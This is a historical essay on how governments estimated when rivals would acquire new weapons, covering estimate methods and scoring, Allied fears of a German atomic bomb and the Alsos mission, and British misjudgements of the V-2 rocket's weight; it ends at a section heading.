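# Intelligence estimates of when rivals would acquire new weapons technologies

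## How governments estimate when a rival will have a new weapon

An arrival estimate is a judgement of the date when a rival will first have a given weapon or capability. Governments have made such estimates since 1939, for atomic bombs, long-range rockets and intercontinental missiles, and have relied on them to decide what to build and sometimes whether to attack. The rival nearly always hides the work, so analysts reason from fragmentary evidence, such as a mine, a half-finished plant or a shipment of chemicals. In July 1948 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) sent President Harry Truman a one-page memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest date that was "remotely possible". The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

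In the United States, the most formal estimates are National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), which the intelligence agencies agree on and address to senior policymakers. The National Intelligence Council, the group of senior analysts now responsible for NIEs, dates the first one to the autumn of 1950. A Special NIE (SNIE) answers a narrower question at short notice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, the agencies first receive terms of reference, then one or more analysts write a draft, and senior officials from every agency work through it, which can take a long time. An agency that still disagrees can record a dissent. Britain's counterpart is the Joint Intelligence Committee, where senior officials from across government review and endorse assessments usually written by the staff of the Joint Intelligence Organisation.

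### What a date claims

Many estimates give both the earliest date a rival could have the weapon if all went well and the most probable date, which is the analysts' best guess. The two can be far apart. In the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Chinese Communist Advanced Weapons Capabilities* (1962), the agencies reasoned that China could explode a plutonium device in early 1963 if its programme had gone quickly and very well since 1960. They thought that unlikely, and expected the first test after 1963, "perhaps by as much as several years". Which date matters depends on the reader. According to a State Department note attached to the July 1949 estimate of Soviet progress, military planners, who "place a premium on being safe", also used these papers, so the estimates assumed the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly.

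Estimates of when a rival "could" have a weapon differ from estimates of when it is likely to, and the word "could" has caused trouble. The National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999) said that Iran could test an intercontinental missile in the second half of the following decade. Analysts disagreed about whether it would, with judgments ranging from "likely before 2010" to less than an even chance by 2015. Opening a 2002 hearing, published as the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 107-467*, Senator Daniel Akaka explained that a "could" date rests on a country's technical, industrial and economic capabilities, while a "likely" date also allows for technical problems, politics and economic delays. Some of the analysts behind the 1999 estimate objected, in the document itself, that so many "coulds" lent credence to missiles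 that might prove implausible. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2000) complained that some readers take "could" to mean "remotely possible" and others take it to mean "will".

The Joint Intelligence Organisation's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) defines "likely" as roughly 55 to 75 per cent and "unlikely" as roughly 25 to 35 per cent, and discourages sentences of the form "if X were to occur then Y might happen". Analysts also state separately how much confidence they have in a judgement, meaning how sound and stable its foundations are. An analyst can think a test by a certain year is 60 per cent likely but have low confidence in that judgement because one new photograph might overturn it.

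Other estimates give a length of time without a starting date. In 1998 a commission that Congress had set up under Donald Rumsfeld concluded that Iran could demonstrate an intercontinental missile at most five years after its leaders decided to build one, but did not say whether they had already done so. The Rumsfeld Commission's *Executive Summary* (1998) warned that the United States might not learn of such a decision for several years, and so could have much less than five years of warning. Robert Walpole, the intelligence officer responsible for the official missile estimates, said in *Speech by Robert D. Walpole* (1998) that the main difference in method was that the agencies had to attach likelihoods to their scenarios and the Commission did not.

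Estimators distinguish between a state's capability to build a weapon and its intent, meaning whether its leaders have decided to build it. The National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005), a collection of declassified documents, shows American analysts learning to keep the two apart. Their 1957 estimate found that up to ten countries had the potential to make nuclear weapons on a limited scale. By 1961 they were separating France and Israel, which had decided to go ahead, from a larger group that only had the means. Intent is much harder to observe than capability, because a reactor is a large building, while a decision may be known to only a dozen people. In 1957 the analysts did not know that France had already made its basic decisions. The 1999 missile estimate projected technical capabilities forward and dealt with intent largely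 by assuming that relations with the United States would not change enough to alter what the states concerned wanted.

### Two routes to fissile material

To make an atomic bomb, a state needs fissile material, which it can get in two ways. One is to enrich uranium. Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, typically to 90 per cent or more for weapons. This is difficult and expensive because the two isotopes are almost identical chemically and physically. The other way is to make plutonium. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which a chemical plant then separates from the spent fuel. Separating two elements is easier than separating two isotopes of one element, but the spent fuel is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding and remote handling.

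Analysts count a rival's fissile material first. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) calls a shortage of it "the main constraining factor" in building nuclear weapons. It is also the part of the programme that outsiders have the best chance of measuring, because the plants are big, take years to build, and consume supplies that leave traces in trade and mining. When American analysts estimated Soviet progress in July 1949, for example, they had proof of a large Soviet programme to produce heavy water, which some reactors use to slow down neutrons. From the likely stock of heavy water, they calculated that these reactors could not make enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. Other reactors use graphite instead. The State Department noted that there were not even "low grade rumors" of suitable graphite in Soviet hands. But because nobody could rule it out,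 and because there were signs of a finished plant that appeared designed to extract plutonium, the analysts kept mid-1950 as the earliest possible date.

Analysts need a separate date for each route a rival could take to a weapon. In the 1962 estimate on China, they gave early 1963 as the earliest date for a plutonium device. They also judged that a suspected enrichment plant at Lanzhou could not produce weapons-grade uranium before 1965, and that a test was possible within a year of a plant starting up.

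An estimate of when a rival will have a nuclear weapon can refer to any of four stages: enough material for a bomb, a first test (though a state can build a bomb without testing one), a weapon that an aircraft or missile can deliver, and a deployed force. People often use one date for all four, so two analysts who agree on every fact can give dates several years apart. Breakout time, for example, covers only the production of enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. In October 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), Iran needed two to three months to produce that material and as much as a year to produce a weapon. In 1962, the U.S. Intelligence Community estimated that China would need up to a year after its first test to produce a few crude bombs, and at least two more years to make a warhead that would fit on a missile.

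The choice of event can also shift a series of estimates. In 1999 the National Intelligence Council dated missile threats from the first flight test instead of from deployment, reasoning that a new missile power might consider itself armed after a single test. The Council acknowledged that this moved its dates a few years earlier. Part of the difference between the 1999 dates and those in older estimates therefore comes from the change in definition.

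### A worked example

Suppose an invented country, Norland, decides in January 2000 to build a bomb by the plutonium route. Analysts in a neighbouring state divide the work into five steps:

- mining and refining uranium, 12 months
- building a reactor, 24 months
- running the reactor and letting the fuel cool, 12 months
- separating the plutonium, 6 months
- making a device and preparing a test, 6 months

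The steps add up to 60 months, which puts the first test in January 2005. That is the earliest possible date if the steps must be done in sequence and the durations are right.

Suppose that each of the five steps has an 80 per cent chance of finishing on time, and that a late step takes an extra year. If the delays are independent, the chance that all five finish on time is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent.

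| Steps that run late | First test | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | January 2005 | 33% |
| One | January 2006 | 41% |
| Two | January 2007 | 20% |
| Three or more | January 2008 or later | 6% |

The most probable date is January 2006. An analyst whose best guess is January 2005 is right that each step will probably finish on time, but the estimate will still be too early about two times in three. With ten steps instead of five, the chance of no delay falls to 11 per cent.

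Independence is a strong assumption. If one shortage, say of trained engineers, delays either every step or none, the chance of finishing in January 2005 rises to 80 per cent, with a 20 per cent chance of finishing in January 2010. The average delay is one year in both cases, but the spread of possible finish dates is quite different.

Other mistakes make the estimate too late. Norland might save a year by refining its uranium while it builds the reactor. Or it might have an enrichment plant that outsiders have not found, and be able to test a uranium bomb in January 2003. Norland has a weapon as soon as the faster route finishes, so the neighbour's estimate would then be two or three years too late. Studying the reactor more carefully would not fix this, and allowing properly for delays there would make the error worse by moving the estimate from 2005 to 2006. If the hidden plant were instead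 due to deliver in January 2005, the estimate that ignored delays would be exactly right, but only by coincidence.

Analysts often estimate how long a rival will take from how long their own country's programme took. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) quotes a June 1947 report that placed the Soviets, at best, where the Americans had been in December 1942, with a small experimental reactor. The United States had taken 31 months to get from there to its first test in July 1945. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, the date the report called "the absolute lower limit". The Soviet test came four months before that. Walpole's 1998 warning against "mirror-imaging" was about this habit. Such estimates can be too early or too late, since a rival may be slower because it is poorer, or faster because it already knows that the weapon works.

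### Scoring an estimate

The terms "overestimate" and "underestimate" are easy to reverse because they refer to the rival's progress, not the length of the wait. An analyst who overestimates a rival thinks it has made more progress than it has, and so predicts too early a date. An analyst who underestimates a rival predicts too late a date, for example by expecting a bomb in four years when it is one year away.

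By this measure, the CIA memorandum of July 1948 was an underestimate on both its dates. Its most probable date was almost four years too late, and its earliest possible date was about ten months too late. The second error is arguably worse, because a best guess will always miss by some margin, while an earliest possible date amounts to an assurance that nothing will happen sooner. An earliest possible date is not wrong just because it passes without a test, as the 1962 estimate's date of early 1963 did for China. But an analyst who always says "next year" can never be caught out by a surprise, so such dates are easy to get right if nobody checks how much room they leave.

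Judgements that state a probability should not be scored by counting hits, because this rewards false certainty, as Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012) show in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*. An analyst who thinks an event is 60 per cent likely can expect 0.6 points if she predicts it with certainty. If she reports 60 per cent instead, and earns 0.6 points when the event happens and 0.4 when it does not, she can expect only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. The Brier score, a standard measure in forecasting, corrects this by setting the penalty equal to the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Her expected penalty is then 0.24 if she reports 60 per cent and 0.40 if she claims certainty.

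A tally that includes only the states that got the bomb makes analysts look more prone to underestimate than they were, because it leaves out forecasts for states that never built one. In the 1957 estimate, analysts gave Japan an even chance of acquiring a bomb and thought Sweden was likely to acquire one, but neither country did. A dated forecast for such a state counts as too early once its date has passed. Repeated forecasts also distort the count. The CIA reissued its mid-1953 date until five days before the Soviet test, and a scorer has to decide whether that was one mistake or several.

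Conditional estimates may be impossible to score if nobody knows when, or whether, the condition was met. In 1998, the Rumsfeld Commission warned that hostile states could threaten the United States with missiles within about five years of deciding to do so. The Arms Control Association's *Rumsfeld Reprise* calls the commission's report "spectacularly wrong" about this main premise. A defender could reasonably answer, on the narrow wording, that nobody has shown when, or whether, Iran made that decision. But the commission also wrote that North Korea and Iran were "even now pursuing" the means to threaten American territory, and most readers would have concluded that the five years had already begun. The fair course is to leave the conditional estimate unscored until someone can date the decision, and to score the statement about what the two countries were doing.

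An estimate can also change the outcome it predicts. In the late 1950s, American analysts counted West Germany among the countries with the greatest potential to build nuclear weapons. They also believed that Washington could stop West Germany from building a bomb by promising it access to American weapons in a world war, and in the early 1960s the United States proposed a shared nuclear force partly for that purpose. West Germany never built a bomb, but that could be because the analysts had exaggerated the danger or because the policy worked. Anyone who scores the forecast as a false alarm is assuming that the policy made no difference.

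## The German atomic bomb, 1939–1945

During the Second World War, Allied scientists and officials feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb before they did, and some expected one as early as 1943. These predictions came from people who understood the physics as well as anyone, but Germany never built a bomb. In June 1942, just as the most alarming predictions were reaching Washington, German leaders decided not to attempt the industrial effort it would take.

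In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin, who had been working with the physicist Lise Meitner, discovered that a uranium atom can split when a neutron strikes it. Physicists quickly saw that this process, fission, might power a bomb. *The Principal Uncertainty*, by the historian Vince Houghton (2013), explains why Germany looked well placed to make one. Germany had taken over the uranium mine at Joachimsthal in Czechoslovakia and stopped selling the ore, as Albert Einstein told President Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939. In 1940 the German army captured Europe's only working heavy water plant, Norsk Hydro in Norway, and probably a large stock of Belgian uranium ore.

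Germany also had the scientists for a bomb project. Many leading scientists on the American project had trained there and thought their German colleagues were at least their equals. Werner Heisenberg, the most eminent physicist still in Germany, toured the United States in the summer of 1939, turned down several jobs and went home. Early in 1940 the Dutch physicist Peter Debye arrived from Berlin, where he had directed the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics. He reported that the authorities had forced him out and that nearly every German expert on atomic physics was now going in and out of the institute.

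Most of this was true, but it concerned Germany's capability, and nobody in London or Washington knew whether German leaders had decided to fund a bomb.

### Dates borrowed from the American timetable

American scientists made their most specific predictions in the summer of 1942, when they had little fresh news from Germany. Their own research had just persuaded them that a bomb would work, need less material than they had thought, and be at least three times as powerful. They assumed that German scientists could reach the same conclusions.

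Houghton takes most of the predictions below from wartime letters and reports. The historian James Hershberg quotes James Conant's prediction in *Conant & the Bomb*. Conant was a chemist who advised on which production methods to fund. Arthur Compton, a physicist, led much of the early bomb research, and Vannevar Bush ran the government's wartime research office. Eugene Wigner and Harold Urey were senior scientists on the project. Wigner's memorandum was still classified when Houghton wrote, so its contents come from later accounts.

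| Written | Author | Germany's supposed position | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1942 | Conant | Ahead by up to a year, "but hardly more" | No date |
| 20 June 1942 | Wigner | Not known | Material for at least one bomb by summer 1943 |
| 22 June 1942 | Compton | About a year ahead | Bombs in use in 1943 |
| 26 June 1942 | Urey | A one-year start | Full-scale isotope separation by mid-1943 |
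| 15 July 1942 | Compton | Reactor already running for two or three months | Radioactive bombs within months |
| 15 December 1942 | Bush | Possibly six months to a year ahead | No date |

Urey estimated that the Germans might have a separation plant running by mid-1943. He expected the Americans to need two years, until mid-1944, to get theirs running. The Germans had started a year earlier, and he thought it unsafe to assume that they had been less efficient. Compton reasoned similarly that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the American bombs were due.

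These estimates were American timelines minus a German head start, so the German date moved whenever the American one did. In May 1942 the Americans hoped to have six bombs by July 1944. By December they expected enough material for six in the first half of 1945. Subtracting the six months to a year that Bush gave for Germany's head start puts a German bomb in 1944, whereas Compton had said 1943. Nobody had learned anything about Germany in between that would explain the change. Bush admitted in his December report that "almost no real information is available", though he still warned Roosevelt in the covering letter that Germany "may well be able to produce super-bombs sooner than we can".

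The head start was itself a guess, and it may have mattered little. The American government had spent only about $300,000 on fission research by November 1941. A year's lead in laboratory work on that scale is weak evidence of who will finish first, because most of the time and money goes into the factories that produce fissile material.

Compton based his July warning to Conant instead on "apparently reliable information" that the Germans had a chain reaction going. He calculated that a large reactor could supply radioactive material for a bomb every day. The information was probably a rumour that the physicist Leo Szilard had sent him six weeks earlier. Szilard had heard it from a friend, who had heard it from the son of a German physicist. Germany had no such reactor, but the fear lasted, and some American officers carried Geiger counters in the Normandy landings of June 1944.

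### What Germany was doing

In June 1942 German physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that they would need at least three to five years to build a bomb with the resources they had. The government then dropped the idea, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Heimlich aufgezeichnete Unterhaltungen deutscher Kernphysiker auf Farm Hall (6./7. August 1945)*, an introduction to the secretly recorded conversations of German physicists whom the British interned after the war. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* dates the decision less exactly, to no later than the end of 1942. Research continued but never became an industrial programme. According to Houghton, the scientists judged isotope separation too difficult in wartime and turned to reactors for powering ships. Heisenberg later estimated that Germany spent about 5 million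 marks on nuclear research, against perhaps 200 or 300 million on rockets.

In June 1942, the German physicists told their government that a bomb would take three to five years, which meant between June 1945 and June 1947. Compton's date was two to four years earlier. The lower end of the German range was about right for a country that made the bomb a priority, since the Americans began building in the summer of 1942 and tested a bomb three years later. It is doubtful that Germany could have matched that pace, given its resources and the bombing, but even if it had, it would have surrendered before it had a weapon.

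By 1945 the German project had not completed the first stage of the plutonium route, which was to build a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. Heisenberg's group built its last experimental reactor in a cave at Haigerloch, in south-west Germany, but it never sustained one. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942.

### Silence, and how the British read it

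In the summer of 1942 the American science administrator Vannevar Bush tried to locate German separation plants by looking for places with an unusual supply of electric power, which any large plant would need. He found no suspicious additions to power stations, but he also found that the existing grid had enough spare capacity to run a plant unnoticed. By late September he accepted that the search was making no progress.

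Other evidence pointed to a small German effort, but the Americans explained it away. German journals were still printing articles on atomic physics and isotope separation, subjects that American censors kept out of print, and American analysts took the articles for deception. The analysts also had a good deal of intelligence about German rockets, partly because people on the ground could watch the test flights, so they took the lack of news about a bomb as a sign of exceptional secrecy.

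This was a mistake in reasoning as well as in fact. If an analyst starts at even odds that Germany has a project, and thinks a real one would escape notice nine times out of ten, hearing nothing should lower her estimate from 50 per cent to about 47. It should fall to about 23 per cent if her sources are so good that a real project would escape notice only three times out of ten. Hearing nothing can never raise the estimate, because she would also hear nothing if there were no project.

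The British had better sources than the Americans and inferred more from the absence of evidence. A committee of British scientists began following German atomic research in April 1940, more than two years before the Americans. It listed the physicists a bomb project would need, then checked German periodicals and university timetables to see what they were publishing and teaching. British intelligence knew about the captured uranium and Germany's efforts to get more heavy water, but never found anything connecting the scientists and materials to a large industrial effort. Britain's codebreakers also read thousands of German messages without finding compelling evidence of a bomb project, according to the political scientist Joshua Rovner in Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues' *Book Review Roundtable*, a set of essays on the 2019 book that grew out of Houghton's dissertation. He adds that the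 Americans gave this finding too little weight because they had no direct access to the source.

Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) suggests that the atomic age might have been prevented if the British had shared what they knew about German heavy water with Washington. By the summer of 1942 an informant at the Norwegian plant had told them that its heavy water was going to only two addresses, the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig. The article takes this as confirmation that the German work was still experimental. Small deliveries to scattered sites do suggest research, but that inference is too strong, because heavy water matters only for one kind of reactor and the deliveries could not rule out a separation plant elsewhere. The Berlin institute was also where the Americans expected to find the bomb project.

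The British were sceptical of the German bomb project but still attacked the heavy water plant. A British glider raid in November 1942 ended in crashes, and the Germans executed the survivors. In February 1943 six Norwegian commandos got in and destroyed half a ton of heavy water. British intelligence first reported that the plant would be out of action for at least two years, then a day later that it should take more than twelve months to become fully effective again. The Germans had repaired it by April 1943, and by the autumn it was nearing its old output. The British had underestimated how quickly the Germans could restore the plant, in the same years that the Americans were overestimating the project as a whole.

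### Alsos and the Strasbourg papers

In September 1943 the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, put Brigadier General Leslie Groves in charge of all foreign atomic intelligence. Groves already ran the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build a bomb. He thought the only way to be sure about Germany was to send people to Europe, which led to the Alsos mission, a small team of soldiers and scientists who followed the advancing armies.

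Much of the work took place beforehand. From January 1944 Groves's officer in London, Major Horace Calvert, compiled lists of German physicists, laboratories, metal refineries and pump makers, and crossed off each plant once he could show it was doing something else. His staff compared aerial photographs of the heaps outside the uranium mines to estimate how much ore was being extracted. In the field, Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash led the soldiers who seized buildings, papers and people, and the physicist Samuel Goudsmit led the scientists who examined them.

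Alsos found little in Italy. In Paris in August 1944, the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie told the team that the Germans had made little progress, but Goudsmit concluded that Joliot-Curie knew nothing about events in Germany. In Belgium, a mining company's uranium manager said the company had sent Germany more than 1,000 tons of refined uranium since 1940. This was alarming, but it showed only that Germany had the material. The team also found leads to Strasbourg. A university catalogue listed three German atomic physicists there, and Dutch scientists at the Philips laboratory in Eindhoven said that special equipment had gone to the city.

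Pash entered Strasbourg on 25 November 1944. The next day he found the physicist Rudolf Fleischmann and several colleagues hiding in a hospital, dressed as medical staff. They refused to help, but Goudsmit learned from letters and papers the scientists had left in their homes, offices and laboratories that the Germans had not separated uranium-235 in any significant amount. The papers also showed that as late as August 1944 they had only recently started work on a reactor and were some way from a chain reaction. He judged that they were about where the Americans had been in 1940. One letterhead gave the address and telephone number of Heisenberg's new laboratory in the village of Hechingen.

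The letters were convincing partly because they were ordinary. Goudsmit described them as the usual gossip between colleagues, and nobody had written them for Allied readers. An analyst who suspected deception could dismiss a journal article, but it was much harder to believe that the Germans had planted years of private letters in several houses in case Alsos searched them.

Within weeks, Bush, who was in France, told General Walter Bedell Smith, chief of staff to the Allied commander, Dwight Eisenhower, what the papers contained. Smith asked whether he should press Eisenhower to speed up the attack, even if that meant heavier casualties, to end the war before Germany had a bomb. Bush said that Eisenhower could take another couple of years if he needed them.

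Groves was more guarded. In December his organisation sent Moe Berg, an armed American agent, to hear Heisenberg lecture in Zurich, with orders to kill him if the Germans seemed close to a bomb. The lecture was on an unrelated topic and too advanced for Berg to follow, but at dinner afterwards Heisenberg said that Germany had almost certainly lost the war. Berg did not kill him. Houghton thinks this removed any remaining doubt, but that seems to give too much weight to a dinner conversation when the Strasbourg papers were much better evidence.

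### Did Groves's organisation make the difference?

Houghton argues that American intelligence got Germany right because Groves alone controlled it. Before September 1943, scientists untrained in espionage worked alongside agencies that knew no physics. The agencies distrusted one another, and Army intelligence officers reported agents of the Office of Strategic Services, the new wartime spy agency, to the FBI. The physicists Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf even proposed that Weisskopf kidnap Heisenberg. Groves won the agencies' cooperation, combined their expertise with the scientists' and had an answer in little more than a year. Houghton blames the later failure to foresee the first Soviet test on the break-up of Groves's organisation.

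All three reviewers in Jackson and colleagues reject the explanation. Timothy McDonnell argues that access mattered instead, because the Americans could be confident about Germany only after an invasion had brought them to its scientists and laboratories, and there was not going to be an invasion of the Soviet Union. Nancy Gallagher worries that a tightly controlled organisation will take on its leader's biases. Rovner suspects that a team whose only purpose was to find a German bomb was bound to be slow to conclude that there was none, and notes that services with wider duties, such as the British codebreakers, may have sensed this months before Strasbourg.

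The timing supports the reviewers. Groves had been in charge for fourteen months when Alsos reached Strasbourg in November 1944, and his staff had continued to treat a German bomb as a serious danger. The organisation stayed the same that month, but its people gained access to German letters. Houghton's case is stronger if it is about speed, since a team with good target lists and priority for transport could search a captured city before the papers disappeared.

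Rovner goes further and doubts that Alsos much needed scientists, describing its work as something a decent detective could have done. That description fits the search of the hospital better than the reading of the letters. Goudsmit said the notes would have meant nothing to an outsider. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but a detective would have struggled to tell from a few remarks about reactor experiments that the Germans were years behind.

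### Was it reasonable to overestimate?

Defenders of the wartime estimates have a good case. Nobody had built a bomb, so nobody knew which obstacles were serious, and Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific head of the American bomb laboratory, warned that the Germans might find a way to separate isotopes in a kitchen sink. Evidence was scarce, and the consequences of coming second looked terrible. Conant thought that a dozen bombs on England might allow a German invasion, and that "three months' delay might be fatal". Rovner agrees that the error was understandable. The Allies were already committed to destroying the Nazi regime, so a false alarm did them little extra harm, while they could have lost the war by missing a real bomb.

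But this is an argument about what to do, and it does not require anyone to believe that Germany was ahead. If a precaution would prevent a loss a hundred times as large as its expense, it is worth taking when the chance of that loss is above 1 per cent. Bush and Conant could have told Roosevelt that a German bomb before 1945 was unlikely and still recommended an all-out programme. A low but honest estimate would also have been easier to revise, because once officials had taken the German lead for granted, they read contrary evidence as deception.

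False alarms were also dangerous. Men died in the glider raid, Berg might have shot Heisenberg needlessly, and if Alsos had found no papers at Strasbourg, Smith might have pressed for a faster and bloodier offensive. The same habit of assuming the worst could do much more damage in a war with more limited aims, or in a decision about whether to start a war.

### Why the Manhattan Project did not stop

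The German threat had been the main argument for spending so heavily. In 1942 the Americans had four possible ways of producing fissile material and could not tell which would work. Hershberg shows that they pursued all four at once chiefly because they feared German competition. Roosevelt approved that plan on 17 June, and by December the estimated cost of the full programme had reached $400 million.

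Two arguments for building the bomb were mixed together from the beginning. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) gave the British government the first technical description of a workable bomb. In it, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls reasoned that the best reply to an enemy's bomb would be the threat to use a similar one. This argument no longer applied once Germany turned out to have no bomb, since American intelligence had already dismissed Japan as a nuclear threat for want of uranium, industry and enough physicists. The other argument did not depend on Germany and could apply to any future rival. In September 1941, Conant said, "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first" (quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History).

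By the end of 1944 the United States was also close to having a usable weapon, and it was still at war with Japan. The *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* predicted that the first bomb would be ready about 1 August 1945, which turned out to be nearly three months after Germany surrendered. McDonnell observes that the news about Germany did not weaken Washington's determination to finish the bomb, and that the possibility of a hostile Soviet Union became the new justification.

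A correct estimate in late 1944 would therefore probably not have stopped the project, but one in early 1942, before the government committed to the factories, might have made it smaller and slower.

The Alsos mission also continued. Robert Furman, the officer who ran Groves's foreign intelligence from day to day, had planned to close the atomic side of the mission once it was clear that Germany had made no progress, and Goudsmit wrote to his wife that he might be home around Christmas. But in early 1945 the government gave the mission more staff and its own equipment, and sent it into Germany to collect uranium and physicists before the Soviet Union could.

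## German rockets, flying bombs and jet aircraft, 1939–1945

During the Second World War, British intelligence tried to find out what Germany was testing at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. The two main weapons were the V-1 flying bomb, a small pilotless jet aircraft, and the V-2 rocket, the first long-range ballistic missile, which the German army called the A-4. Each carried a warhead of about a ton, and Germany fired both at London in 1944. British analysts were right that the weapons existed, but for more than a year they thought the rocket was several times heavier than it was, and they repeatedly prepared for attacks months before they came.

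### The first warnings

In the autumn of 1939 an anonymous correspondent offered the British naval attaché in Oslo a report on German technical developments. The British accepted by changing the opening words of a German-language news broadcast, as the writer had asked. The report arrived in November and described two kinds of radar, work on rockets and an experimental station at Peenemünde. Some officials suspected a hoax because they thought no one man could know so much, according to *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of Basil Collier's official history of Britain's air defence (1957). Much of the report proved accurate, but the British heard almost nothing more about rockets for three years.

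The German army had settled the rocket's main features in 1936, and a test rocket first flew as intended on 3 October 1942. Late that year an agent sent London the first of several reports of trials on the Baltic. In April 1943 the War Office alerted the Vice-Chiefs of Staff, and the government put Duncan Sandys, a junior minister, in charge of an inquiry.

R. V. Jones, the physicist who ran scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, accused the War Office's analysts of "barking too soon", when nobody knew enough about the rocket to take countermeasures. He made the criticism in *Scientific Intelligence*, a 1947 lecture that the CIA later reprinted. Sandys thought it more urgent to establish that the rocket existed, and to prepare for the worst, than to find out exactly what it was like. Events partly support Sandys, since the government bombed Peenemünde a year before anyone knew what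 the rocket weighed, but his inquiry also produced some very inaccurate figures.

### A rocket several times too heavy

| Date | Source | Total weight | Warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April 1943 | War Office paper | 9.5 tons | 1.25 tons |
| 14 May 1943 | Sandys | 70 tons | Up to 10 tons |
| 26 June 1943 | Jones's section | 40–80 tons | – |
| 28 June 1943 | Sandys | 60–100 tons | 2–8 tons of explosive |
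| Autumn 1943 | Ten of eleven British experts | – | 1–5 tons at 200 miles, up to 15 tons at 130 miles |
| November 1943 | Stafford Cripps, aircraft production minister | 60–70 tons thought possible | 10 tons |
| 16 July 1944 | Jones | – | Possibly 3–7 tons |
| 10 August 1944 | Jones | About 12 tons | About 1 ton |
| Actual | | Nearly 13 tons | Just under 1 ton |

The War Office's first figures were close to correct by luck, since they were for an imaginary rocket 95 feet long, about twice the true length, fired from a launcher a hundred yards long.

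In June 1943 photographs of Peenemünde showed rockets that appeared to be about 38 feet long and 7 feet across. To estimate their weight, the experts had to guess what was inside. Most assumed cordite, the solid propellant used in British rockets, because hardly anyone in Britain had worked on liquid fuel. A cylinder of those dimensions has a volume of about 41 cubic metres, and cordite weighs about 1.6 tons per cubic metre, so a cylinder full of it would weigh about 65 tons. The experts had also overestimated the width. The body was about five and a half feet across, so using 7 feet increased the calculated volume by about 60 per cent.

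The V-2 carried only about nine tons of alcohol and liquid oxygen. Solid propellant burns inside the rocket's case, so the whole case must withstand the pressure, but a liquid-fuel rocket can carry its fuel in light tanks and pump it into a small, strong combustion chamber. One prisoner had told the British that the fuel was alcohol, but other prisoners had told them many other things, and they had no particular reason to believe him.

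The supposed weight led to further mistakes. Sandys (1943) reasoned in August that such a heavy rocket would probably need firing sites with railway lines and turntables. Other experts insisted that it must be fired from a mortar, and photographic interpreters spent months looking for one. The Germans could in fact launch a V-2 from a small concrete platform. The Ministry of Home Security calculated that ten-ton warheads landing on London every hour for a month could in theory kill 108,000 people, and by early autumn the government had plans to move 100,000 Londoners to safer areas.

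Late in the summer of 1943 Isaac Lubbock, a British fuel expert, visited the United States and saw experiments with liquid fuels and with pumps to feed them to the engine. Within days of his return he sketched a liquid-fuel rocket the size of those at Peenemünde. Ten of the eleven members of an expert committee then agreed that such a rocket could reach London. Lubbock had refuted the claim that the rocket was impossible, but the estimated weight did not come down, because the committee had calculated how much a rocket of that size could carry rather than how much the German one did carry.

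Jones concluded that an expert on British weapons should be treated as one more source, who reports on the laws of nature and can be wrong, and that an independent scientist trained in intelligence should have the last word. The rule is sensible, but Jones overstated his own record when he contrasted the experts' estimate of the rocket's weight, 80 tons, with his own of 12. He reached 12 tons only in August 1944. In June 1943 his own section had estimated 40 to 80 tons, in a report that German History in Documents and Images reproduces under the title *Miracle Weapons*.

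### Lord Cherwell's doubts

Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, put the case against the rocket to the Defence Committee on 29 June 1943. He found it hard to believe that the Germans would spend so much effort on a weapon so unwieldy and so far beyond what experts thought possible. He suspected an elaborate hoax to hide some other weapon, possibly a flying bomb. He thought it suspicious that the rockets at Peenemünde were lying in the open without camouflage.

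Much of Cherwell's argument was sound. There was no sixty-ton rocket, and one that needed enormous launchers within reach of British bombers would have been a poor weapon. The Germans did have a flying bomb, which was cheaper and quicker to make than the rocket and reached London first. Even the real V-2 was a doubtful use of resources, and "CROSSBOW", in the American official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, judges the V-1 the more efficient of the two. But Cherwell was wrong to treat the case against a sixty-ton rocket as a case against any rocket. He also wrongly assumed that the Germans would not pour resources into a weapon that made little military sense.

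Sandys and Jones had a good argument against a hoax. A successful hoax would lead the British to bomb Peenemünde, so the Germans would try one only if the station did not matter to them. Jones's evidence that it did matter was a circular about petrol coupons that a clerk in the German Air Ministry had sent to the air force's experimental stations. The clerk had apparently listed the stations in order of importance, with Peenemünde above some that Jones knew to be important. Jones told the committee that the case for the rocket was stronger than his case for German radio beams had been in 1940, when Cherwell had backed him. He would not say when the Germans would be ready to use the rocket.

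The committee decided to attack, and on the night of 17 August 1943 the Royal Air Force sent 597 bombers to Peenemünde. In October, Cherwell still predicted that the rocket would turn out to be "a mare's nest". He was still imagining a rocket of about sixty tons, an overestimate that had made the real weapon easier to doubt.

### Finding the flying bomb

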